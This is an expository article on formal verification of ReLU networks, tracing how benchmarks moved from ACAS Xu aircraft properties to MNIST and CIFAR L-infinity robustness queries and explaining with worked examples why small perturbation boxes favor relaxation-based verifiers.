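# How neural network verification came to be tested on MNIST and CIFAR robustness queries, and which methods this favored

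## What a verifier is asked to prove, and how relaxations prove it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Ordinary testing checks only finitely many inputs, and a classifier that labels an image correctly may still mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example, and they have written many programs, known as attacks, that search for one. An attack that finds none does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that follows the network's gradients, found no misclassified copy with 200 steps and ten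 random restarts. An exhaustive search under the same limit on pixel changes found a copy that the network labeled a two.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions by proof. Around 2017 the leading test for verifiers was a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. By 2019 it was whether an image classifier keeps its answer when every pixel may change a little. Many verifiers of that period work by relaxation, which means replacing the network with a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. We need to know what these verifiers compute to judge whether the new test favored them.

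### The form of a query

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. Every layer but the last then applies an activation function, which in the networks discussed here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). For an input z, a ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it has two linear pieces: 0 when z is negative and z otherwise. If we knew which piece every ReLU was on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and linear programming, a fast and mature technique, could answer questions about it. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of pieces. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any instance of the logic problem 3-SAT into a ReLU network and a property to check. No known method is fast on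 every network, so a verifier's speed has to be measured on particular problems, and the result depends on which problems are chosen.

A verification query consists of an input region C, a network f, and a condition P on the output. The verifier must prove that P holds for f(x) for every x in C, or find a counterexample. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, put all such queries into one form by adding P to the network as extra layers. The extended network has a single output, and P holds throughout C if the minimum of that output over C is positive. Verification becomes a minimization problem, and the minimum is the margin by which P holds.

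### An aircraft query and an image query

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example of a control network, one that takes a few physical inputs and issues commands or advice. An early version stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totaling under 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side), and the lowest score marks the best action.

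Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 7 requires that a network for large vertical separations never advise a strong turn. Its input region covers distances from 0 to 60,760 feet, every bearing and heading, speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft itself, and speeds from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Other properties are narrower. Property 5 places the intruder between 250 and 400 feet away and within a small range of bearings, but still allows it any speed from 0 to 400 feet per second.

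An L-infinity robustness query starts instead from a single image and a number epsilon. Its region contains every image that differs from the given one by at most epsilon in each pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The name comes from the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest component. The region is a box with sides of length 2 × epsilon, trimmed wherever a pixel would leave the range from 0 to 1. The condition is that the classifier gives all these images the same label. With ten classes, the score for this label must exceed each of the nine others.

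| | ACAS Xu, property 7 | L-infinity robustness query |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 physical quantities | 784 pixels (MNIST, handwritten digits) or 3,072 color values (CIFAR-10, small photographs) |
| Region | a wide range of flight states | a small box around one image |
| Condition | neither strong turn has the lowest score | the image's label has the highest score |
| How queries multiply | one for each pairing of a property with a network | one for each test image |

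The difference in the last row affects how researchers report results. On ACAS Xu they usually count the properties that a verifier settles, and Bunel and colleagues used a set of 188. On images they report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the stated epsilon. Katz and colleagues also posed L-infinity robustness queries to an ACAS Xu network, around five arbitrary flight states, so the type of network does not dictate the type of query.

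### Stable ReLUs, intervals and triangles

Suppose a verifier has shown that the input z of a ReLU stays between l and u over the query region. If u is at most 0, the ReLU always outputs 0. If l is at least 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it with an exact linear formula. If z can take either sign, the ReLU is unstable. Stability depends only on the network and the region, but loose values of l and u will make some stable ReLUs look unstable, and the verifier then can't make this replacement.

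Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get bounds. It starts with the range of each input and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b, if the incoming ranges have a vector of midpoints m and a vector of half-widths r, the outgoing ranges have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. At a ReLU, the method applies the ReLU to both ends of the range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice. The bounds are loose because the method ignores how units depend on one another and lets each reach its extreme value independently.

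A tighter alternative comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which introduced a verifier called Planet. Picture the graph of an unstable ReLU, with z running from l to u on the horizontal axis and the output y on the vertical. The graph is a bent line, flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rising to (u, u). Join its two ends with a straight line and the result is a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Three constraints describe it:

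- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Since all three constraints are linear, a linear program can minimize the network's output with every unstable ReLU replaced by its triangle. Each triangle depends on the bounds l and u, which Planet first computes with interval arithmetic and then refines by linear programming.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a small network. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. One ReLU computes a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and the output is y = −a − b. The query is whether y always exceeds −5. It does, because a + b equals the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, which is at most 4.

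Interval arithmetic cannot show this. It finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 4 and concludes only that y ≥ −8, as if both could be 4 at once. The triangles do better. With l = −4 and u = 4, the third constraint gives a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. Add the two and the inputs cancel, leaving a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4 and the property holds. Planet proves it from bounds alone, before its search begins. (The paper prints the refined lower bound as −3, which must be a slip, since the input x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives exactly −4.)

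A proof about the triangles also holds for the network. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, explain why by comparing the set of outputs the network can produce over the region with the larger convex set that the relaxation allows. If no point in the larger set changes the label, no point in the smaller one can. But the larger set may contain points that change the label even when the network can't produce them. In the toy network, when x₁ + x₂ = 0, the triangles permit a = b = 2, although the network produces a = b = 0. A deeper network would carry such impossible combinations into later layers, where they can make a robust image look vulnerable.

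Even linear programs take a lot of computing time when a verifier must solve one for every image and every wrong label. Wong and Kolter avoid solving them by using the dual, a companion problem that every linear program has. Any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original, though not necessarily the best one. Wong and Kolter choose a feasible solution by formula and compute its bound in a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. This is a form of bound propagation, which computes a relaxation layer by layer, as intervals or as linear bounds on each unit. Bound propagation gives up some tightness for speed, which lets it handle larger networks.

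### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that uses only a relaxation is incomplete. Its proofs are sound, but it can fail to prove a true property, and running it longer will not help. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Attacks such as PGD can disprove robustness but cannot prove it.

One route to completeness is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the paper behind the verifier MIPVerify, give each unstable ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1, along with these constraints:

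- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·d
- y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

Setting d = 0 forces y = 0, and setting d = 1 forces y = z, so the encoding is exact. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, y can be largest where its two upper limits meet, at d = (z − l)/(u − l). Both limits then equal u(z − l)/(u − l), which gives the upper side of Ehlers's triangle. The relaxation therefore differs from the exact method only in allowing fractional values of d.

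In practice, users give complete verifiers a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one, settling some queries and leaving others open, although a user can raise the limit and expect more answers. Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, proved property 1 on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7. For images, the reported accuracy depends on how timeouts are counted. Gowal and colleagues gave a MILP solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a linear relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as vulnerable if that failed too. The resulting certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images for which the network is robust.

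### Branch and bound

Most complete verifiers combine relaxation with case splitting, an approach called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the output over the whole region, usually with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise the verifier looks for a counterexample, meaning an input with a negative output. If it finds none, it splits the query into cases and repeats the procedure on each. It can split by dividing the input region or by fixing one unstable ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. Fixing a ReLU removes its triangle relaxation, so bounds tend to improve as cases get smaller. At worst the verifier fixes every ReLU, leaving a collection of ordinary linear programs.

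Splitting a problem into cases can make up for weak bounds. On the toy network, the triangle relaxation completed the proof without splitting, while interval arithmetic gave only y ≥ −8. If we split on the sign of x₁ + x₂, one ReLU outputs 0 in each case and the other outputs at most 4, so intervals give y ≥ −4 and the two cases complete the proof. Splitting the input ranges also works but takes more cases. Halving the range of x₁ improves the bound only to −6, and halving the range of x₂ as well, which makes four boxes, improves it to −4.

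Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet fit the same description, although their creators had presented them as solvers in the tradition of automated logic. Reluplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it repeatedly. Its relaxation is looser than the triangle because it replaces the slanted side with the flat limit y ≤ u. Planet fixes ReLUs as active or inactive one at a time and uses the triangles to discard assignments that cannot lead to a counterexample.

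These tools differ in how much of a proof comes from bounds and how much from search. On 20 ACAS Xu properties, Bunel and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 milliseconds per case for Planet and 0.30 seconds for Reluplex. Their own method, which recomputes the triangle relaxation for every case, took 1.81 seconds per case but examined far fewer cases. Reluplex searches a lot, but it also relies on bounds. Its proofs of property 1 took about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or some 37,000 per network, a minute fraction of the 2^300 combinations that 300 ReLUs allow in principle. Katz and colleagues report that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often settled all the others. A "relaxation-based method" is a verifier that gets most of its proofs from relaxations, so the label is a matter of degree. It covers incomplete verifiers and also complete ones that split cases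 only when their bounds are too loose to complete the proof.

### Three ways to train the network

How hard a query is depends on the network's weights as well as its size, so it also depends on how the network was trained. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error, on unmodified training examples. Adversarial training, described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), replaces each training input with a perturbed version found by an attack. Certified training uses a relaxation to compute an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, and minimizes that bound.

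Tjeng and colleagues distinguish adversarial training from certified training by how each estimates the worst-case loss, which usually takes too much computation to find exactly. Adversarial training minimizes an estimate that can be too low, because an attack may miss the worst perturbation, while certified training minimizes an upper bound, which can only be too high. To make this bound small, certified training must produce a network on which the relaxation is reasonably tight, so it is a form of verification-friendly training, meaning any training intended to make later proofs easier. Another form penalizes unstable ReLUs directly, so that a complete verifier has fewer ReLUs to split into cases.

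## The published record: which networks and properties were tested from 2017 to 2020

As verification moved from control networks to image robustness, researchers turned to image data, settled on the L-infinity robustness query, and began to test networks trained to withstand small input changes. These three developments appeared separately at first. In 2017, Reluplex was tested on L-infinity queries about aircraft control networks, while the first version of MIPVerify was tested on handwritten digits but measured input changes differently. The certified-training papers of late 2017 and early 2018 combined all three, and later verifiers used the same kind of test.

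### Aircraft, vehicles and a few digits

Katz and colleagues chose ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, because its developers had a problem certifying it. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters but had not proved that it behaved correctly. The ten properties describe what the system should do, such as not ordering needless turns. Reluplex showed that property 8 was false by finding a flight state in which the network's advice disagreed with the original lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

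The same paper also reports a smaller set of robustness queries, which tested five limits on the input change, from 0.01 to 0.1, around each of the five flight states. Katz and colleagues expected robustness to vary between inputs and concluded that someone would have to set an acceptable limit for each one. The image benchmarks that followed instead applied a single limit, epsilon, to every image in a test set.

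In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Its six inputs give the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. For each of 100 examples, Ehlers searched for the largest epsilon, up to 0.05, for which changing every input by at most epsilon leaves the prediction the same. Each search halved the remaining range until it was no wider than 0.002, which took five queries per example, or 500 in all. These queries have the form of L-infinity robustness queries, although the network's inputs are not images.

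Ehlers also tested an MNIST classifier with 1,341 nodes. It was a cut-down version of LeNet, a standard digit-recognition network, because a single linear program took more than half an hour on the original. All the queries about image noise used the same image of a 3. One tested whether the network could classify it as a 4 if every pixel away from the border changed by up to 0.08. Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that it could not. This query is close to the later standard one, but it considers only one wrong label and holds the border fixed. Another query limited how much the noise could differ between neighboring pixels, to imitate stains on scanned paper.

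Nicholas Carlini and three of Reluplex's creators soon applied Reluplex to MNIST. They wanted a reliable way to compare defenses against adversarial examples, so they looked for the closest input that a network labels differently, which they called a ground-truth adversarial example. They found it by running Reluplex repeatedly to check whether an adversarial example existed within a given distance. The median search took two to three days on an MNIST network with only 72 ReLUs, according to a message from Katz that Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) cite for comparison in *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

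That paper is the first version of the MIPVerify work, and its tests differ from those in the final version. Tjeng and Tedrake used two MNIST networks, one the same size as Carlini's and one with 60 ReLUs. For one image of each digit, they computed the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each of the nine other digits, which makes 90 problems per network. They did not fix an epsilon. The printed results are for the L1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels, but the paper reports similar performance for L-infinity. They also searched over versions of each image blurred with a 5 × 5 filter meant to imitate camera shake.

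Control networks remained in use after these image tests began. Bunel and colleagues use L-infinity robustness as their worked example of a property, but the benchmark in the 2018 revision of their paper contains no image robustness queries. It consists of Ehlers's 500 vehicle queries, 188 properties of ACAS Xu networks, and 27 new problems called PCAMNIST. For the new problems, they compressed each MNIST digit into between 5 and 784 numbers and trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones. Each query tests whether the score for "odd" can exceed the score for "even" by a chosen margin. This first experimental comparison of complete verifiers excluded incomplete ones and mostly used networks with five or six physical inputs.

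### The L-infinity query takes over

Wong and Kolter, and separately Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, developed a training method together with the relaxation used to prove its results. Each group trained an MNIST network for an epsilon of 0.1. The query was part of the method, because certified training requires specifying in advance which changes the network must withstand. In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng, Huan Zhang and others released Fast-Lin, a bound-propagation verifier that computes a lower bound on the smallest change that alters the label. The networks they tested it on included small MNIST networks with ordinary training.

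*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) introduced a verifier of the same name based on abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that pushes a whole set of inputs through a computation at once. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the property tested was resistance to brightening. For a given limit δ, each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ may take any value between its own and 1, and all other pixels stay fixed. With δ = 0.2, a pixel at 0.85 may rise as far as 1, while a pixel at 0.6 cannot change. Every image in this region also lies in the L-infinity box with epsilon equal to δ, so a proof for the box would also establish the brightening property, but a proof of the brightening property would not cover the whole box.

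These experiments also tested Reluplex on image classifiers. With an hour per property, AI2's most precise setting proved 45 of 60 brightening properties on an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units. Reluplex proved none but found some counterexamples.

Later in 2018, DeepZ, a faster verifier of the same kind, was tested on the L-infinity query itself, using the first 100 images of each test set and networks trained in three ways. In September 2018, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues had already described this query, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, as the most common choice in the literature on robustness and verification, and as "a canonical benchmark". When Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepPoly in 2019, they illustrated the problem with two attacks on MNIST images, an L-infinity change and a rotation.

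The table lists the main tests. The entries for Wong and Kolter and for Raghunathan's group show the MNIST network that each later shared with the developers of MIPVerify.

| Year | Verifier or paper | Networks | Size | Property | Limit on the change | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Reluplex | 45 ACAS Xu networks | 300 ReLUs each | ten requirements; L-infinity robustness at five flight states | 0.01 to 0.1 (robustness only) | ordinary |
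| 2017 | Planet | vehicle-collision classifier | 21 ReLUs, plus pooling | L-infinity robustness | up to 0.05 | ordinary |
| 2017 | Planet | MNIST classifier | 1,341 nodes | noise on one image | 0.08 and 0.12 | ordinary |
| 2017 | MIPVerify, first version | two MNIST classifiers | 60 and 72 ReLUs | smallest change, or blur, that produces a chosen label | none fixed | ordinary |
| 2017 | Wong and Kolter | MNIST classifier | 4,804 ReLUs | L-infinity robustness | 0.1 | certified |
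| 2018 | Raghunathan's group | MNIST classifier | 500 ReLUs | L-infinity robustness | 0.1 | certified |
| 2018 | Bunel and colleagues | vehicle-collision, ACAS Xu and PCAMNIST networks | at most 300 ReLUs on ACAS Xu | local robustness; requirements; score margins | varies | ordinary |
| 2018 | Fast-Lin | MNIST classifiers | two or three layers of 20 units | lower bound on the smallest change | none fixed | ordinary |
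| 2018 | AI2 | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 60 to 53,000 units | brightening | 0.001 to 0.085 | ordinary |
| 2018 | DeepZ | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 610 to 88,500 units | L-infinity robustness | up to 0.3 (MNIST) and 0.012 (CIFAR-10) | ordinary, adversarial and certified |
| 2019 | MIPVerify, final version | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 400 to 107,496 ReLUs | L-infinity robustness | 0.1 to 0.4 (MNIST); 2/255 and 8/255 (CIFAR-10) | certified and adversarial |

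This record shows what researchers tested and in what order, but it can't establish why a method did well, because the inputs, query regions and training all changed between the first rows and the last, and the networks grew by a factor of several hundred. Authors also tend to choose problems that their own tools can finish, as Ehlers did by simplifying LeNet.

The effects of network size and training are especially hard to separate. The DeepZ experiments compare ordinary and robust training only on networks with up to about 4,900 hidden units. The published results for the larger networks, with 34,688 to 88,500 units, cover only versions with certified training, so it is unclear how much the verifier contributed to DeepZ's robustness proofs on 88,500 units. AI2 is a partial exception, since its convolutional networks of up to 53,000 units had ordinary training, but the brightening property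 allows far fewer changes than an L-infinity query with the same limit.

### The reasons authors gave

The most common reason was that defenses against adversarial examples kept failing. Tjeng and Tedrake wrote in 2017 that new attacks often soon defeated both specially trained networks and programs meant to detect adversarial inputs. Xiao and colleagues, including Madry, made the same complaint a year later. They added that nobody could yet be certain that a defense would survive the next attack, even if it had survived many, as the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues had. A proof would rule out any further successful attack within the images and changes it covers. It would have to measure change the same way as the defense being tested, which for many defenses meant using the L-infinity norm.

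AI2's developers used it to compare defenses on one MNIST architecture, which they trained in the ordinary way and with three published defenses. For each of 20 images, they measured how far the image could move in the direction chosen by a simple gradient-based attack while AI2 could still prove that the label stays the same. The average distance was 0.026 for the ordinary network, 0.209 for the one trained against PGD, and 0.031 and 0.042 for the other two defenses. This suggests that training against PGD helps a great deal, though the provable distance depends on how tight the relaxation is as well as on how robust the network is.

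Safety was the other stated motive. Gehr and colleagues say research had concentrated on robustness around individual inputs because of attacks carried out in the physical world and attacks on networks whose inner workings the attacker can't see. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the paper behind the verifier Neurify, Wang et al. (2018) name autonomous driving, aircraft collision avoidance and malware detection as the applications at risk, but their example property is robustness to small changes around a given image. Authors could therefore cite the same safety concerns as the ACAS Xu work while taking their example from image classification.

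Convenience probably mattered too, since anyone could download MNIST and its labels supply the property to be proved. Ehlers picked it because it was the dataset researchers most often used to compare machine-learning methods. Writing a requirement for ACAS Xu takes some knowledge of what an aircraft should do, while the MNIST test set provides 10,000 robustness queries for each network and each epsilon without any further thought about the network's purpose.

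Epsilon also lets a researcher set the difficulty. This advantage has to be inferred from the results, but even the earliest ones show it. Around one of the flight states that Katz and colleagues tested, Reluplex needed 6 seconds with an epsilon of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, with 0.1. Planet solved Ehlers's MNIST noise query in under two minutes when the noise limit was 0.08, but failed to solve it in four hours when the limit was 0.12. Benchmark designers wanted this kind of control. Bunel and colleagues built PCAMNIST to vary the number of inputs, the depth, the width and the margin one at a time, and they found that properties which hold or fail by a small margin are much harder to settle.

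Some of the same authors had doubts about the L-infinity query. Tjeng and Tedrake tested blurring in response to the objection that independent changes to single pixels are unlikely in natural images. In the final version of their paper, written with Kai Xiao, they still say that an important open direction is to find a class of changes that produce images people would consider similar. The brightening tests for AI2 and the rotations in the DeepPoly paper were other attempts at more natural changes. Unlike the L-infinity query, none of these alternatives had a ready supply of networks trained to withstand it.

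### Networks passed from group to group

A new verifier is easiest to judge on a network for which someone has already published a bound. For this reason, Tjeng and Tedrake initially matched the size and accuracy of Carlini's network. By the final version of their paper, they could use networks shared by Wong, Raghunathan, Jonathan Uesato, Zhang and Weng. To compare their verifier with Reluplex and several incomplete verifiers, they took two small MNIST networks and the other tools' measurements from the Fast-Lin work.

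Their main experiment covers eleven networks, nine on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, all trained for robustness. Five came from Wong's group, three were trained for the experiment with that group's public code, and one came from Raghunathan's group. These nine all had certified training. The other two had adversarial training with PGD and a penalty that pushes many weights toward zero.

This follows almost inevitably from reusing networks that have published bounds. For the nine networks with certified training, the earlier bound came from the same relaxation that the training had optimized. The comparison therefore favors the older method, which makes an improvement on its bound more impressive. But the only networks with ordinary training in the final MIPVerify paper are the two small ones from Fast-Lin, so its main results can't show how the verifier would perform on a large network trained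 without robustness in mind.

Architectures also seem to have spread from paper to paper. The medium-sized MNIST network in the DeepZ experiments has 4,804 hidden units, exactly as many as Wong and Kolter's, so the two probably share a design. Papers also used the same values of epsilon. The final MIPVerify paper and the one by Xiao and colleagues both use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 color levels. With the same dataset and epsilon, authors could compare their certified accuracy with a rival's even when the networks differed, though the results depended on both the training and the verifier.

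Because Ehlers and Katz's group had put their files online, Bunel and colleagues could also reuse the older vehicle and ACAS Xu queries, and they wrote software to convert problems between the two formats. Ehlers ended the Planet paper by hoping that open tools would encourage people to develop verifiers alongside network architectures that are easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues pursued a version of this idea in 2018 under the name "co-design", training networks to be both robust and quick to verify. They measured the result with MIPVerify because its code was open and it was the fastest verifier they knew of. Tjeng and Xiao worked on both MIPVerify and the co-designed networks.

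## Mathematical analysis: why a small box around an image suits relaxations

The 2017 tests showed that a query gets much harder as epsilon grows. For verifiers built on relaxations, the geometry of a single ReLU explains much of this increase in difficulty.

### The error from one ReLU

The triangle that replaces an unstable ReLU has base −l and height u, so its area is −lu/2. Halving both l and u therefore quarters the area. A stable ReLU needs no triangle and adds no error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines relaxation error as the area between a ReLU and its linear bounds.

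Area somewhat overstates how fast the final bound improves, because that bound depends on a height. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses the vertical gap instead. The triangle's upper side is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l). Halving both l and u only halves this gap.

Halving epsilon usually tightens the relaxation more than either figure suggests, because the range of z is rarely centered on zero. Take a ReLU in the first layer whose input z equals c at the image. Over the box, z runs from c − r to c + r, where r is epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the weights (ignoring the trimming at 0 and 1). The triangle's area is then (r² − c²)/2 if r exceeds |c|, and zero otherwise. Halving epsilon halves r but leaves c unchanged. With c = 0.8, reducing r from 2 to 1 cuts the area from 1.68 to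 0.18 and the vertical gap from 0.84 to 0.18. Both reach zero once r falls to 0.8.

A small epsilon therefore removes error twice. Fewer ReLUs are unstable, and those that remain unstable have smaller triangles.

If the box is small enough, every ReLU is stable and the network is linear over the box. The minimum output is then the output at the image minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the linear function's coefficients. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that such a box exists around any image at which no ReLU's input is exactly zero. Some work before Reluplex considered only regions of this kind. Katz and colleagues objected that this makes the problem convex but verifies only an approximation of the desired property.

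### A worked example with two ReLUs

Consider a network with two inputs and these units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The box is centered at (1, 0.2), where y = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and the property to prove is y > −2. The inputs here are not pixels, so the box does not have to be clipped to a valid pixel range.

With epsilon = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The first ReLU's input ranges from 1.0 to 1.4 and the second's from 0.6 to 1.0, so both are stable. Substituting the exact formulas gives y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Linear bounds give this minimum exactly. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, so it gives only h₁ ≥ 1.0 and h₂ ≤ 1.0, hence y ≥ 0.

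With epsilon = 1, x₁ runs from 0 to 2 and x₂ from −0.8 to 1.2. The first ReLU's input lies between −0.8 and 3.2 and the second's between −1.2 and 2.8, so both ReLUs are unstable. The true minimum of y is −1.6, reached for instance at (1, −0.8), so the property still holds. Interval bounds give h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 2.8, hence y ≥ −2.8, which is too weak to prove the property.

Linear bounds like DeepPoly's also fail. DeepPoly keeps the upper side of each triangle but only one line below the ReLU, either y = 0 or y = z. With a single line on each side, the verifier can substitute backward until the output is bounded by a linear function of the inputs, without a linear program. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that DeepPoly picks whichever lower line leaves less area. The line y = 0 leaves an area of u(u − l)/2 and y = z leaves −l(u − l)/2, so DeepPoly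 takes y = z when u is at least −l. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) proves this rule.

Here u is larger than −l for the first ReLU, so its lower line has slope 1. For the second ReLU only the upper line matters, because h₂ enters y with a minus sign:

- h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂
- h₂ ≤ 2.8(x₁ − x₂ + 1.2)/4 = 0.7(x₁ − x₂) + 0.84
- y ≥ 0.3x₁ + 1.7x₂ − 0.84

The last expression has a minimum of −2.2, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −0.8. This is below −2, so the proof fails.

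This failure comes from using one fixed lower line. A linear program that keeps both lower sides of the first triangle gives a lower bound of −1.96, just enough to prove the property. Bound propagation gives the same bound if the first ReLU's lower line has slope 0.7, because x₁ then cancels and leaves y ≥ 1.4x₂ − 0.84, whose right side is −1.96 at worst. Later verifiers optimize this slope.

The table adds an intermediate box, with epsilon = 0.5.

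| | epsilon 0.1 | epsilon 0.5 | epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ReLUs | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total area of the triangles | 0 | 0.18 | 2.96 |
| True minimum of y | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Linear program over the triangles | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.96 |
| Linear bounds, one lower line per ReLU | 0.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

Doubling epsilon from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the error of the linear bounds by six, from 0.1 to 0.6. The error grows because the second ReLU's triangle gets larger and the first ReLU, which had no triangle before, now has one.

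Intervals behave differently because some of their error does not come from unstable ReLUs. Mao and colleagues show this with a network made only of linear layers. The exact half-width of an output is epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of the multiplied-out weights, while intervals take absolute values layer by layer and so lose any cancellation between layers. In the example with both ReLUs stable, the exact half-width is 2 × epsilon and the interval half-width is 4 × epsilon. Shrinking the box in this example makes linear bounds exact but leaves intervals twice as wide as necessary. Intervals may still complete a proof because their error shrinks in proportion to epsilon.

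A single split also completes the proof at epsilon = 1. Divide the box according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = h₁ ≥ 0.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ exactly. With h₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ as before, y ≥ 2x₂ ≥ −1.6.

The first ReLU is still unstable in the second case, but its lower line touches the ReLU at the true minimum, so it adds no error there. Splitting on the first ReLU instead would tighten the bound less. Where x₁ + x₂ is positive, the bound on h₁ is the same line as before, so minimizing over the whole box gives −2.2 again. To improve on that, a verifier would have to use the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 in the minimization, which raises the bound to −1.96.

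### How error accumulates with depth

In a deeper network, the ranges l and u for each layer come from bounds on the layers before it. Suppose the example at epsilon = 1 has another layer that computes max(0, y + 2). The true minimum of y is −1.6, so the new ReLU's input is never below 0.4 and the ReLU is stable. A verifier that has only the bound y ≥ −2.2 must allow inputs down to −0.2, so it treats the ReLU as unstable and relaxes it with a triangle, which loosens the bounds for the next layer.

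*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) separates two losses of precision at each layer. The first occurs when the verifier encloses the possible inputs to the layer's ReLUs in a larger, simpler set, such as a box. The second occurs when it replaces each ReLU with linear bounds over that set. Both losses get worse as the box around the image grows.

The weights of later layers determine how much each ReLU's relaxation error affects the output. Tang analyzes relaxations whose upper and lower lines are parallel, as in Fast-Lin, and bounds the total error by a sum over the unstable ReLUs. Each ReLU contributes its vertical gap, −lu/(u − l), times the absolute value of the coefficient with which the later layers carry its output forward. As an example, Tang considers networks with d units per layer, no biases, and every weight equal to 1/d^p. Each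 layer then multiplies an incoming error by d^(1−p). With 100 units per layer, that factor is 0.1 if p = 1.5 and 10 if p = 0.5. The outputs shrink or grow at the same rate, so the example shows how weights scale an error from layer to layer but does not prove that relaxations of deep networks are looser relative to the output.

Mao and colleagues measure the relative looseness of intervals by defining tightness as the exact width of the output divided by the width that intervals give. For linear networks with random initial weights, they prove that tightness falls exponentially with the network's depth and polynomially with its width. Training can change this, which is why certified training matters so much to the later results.

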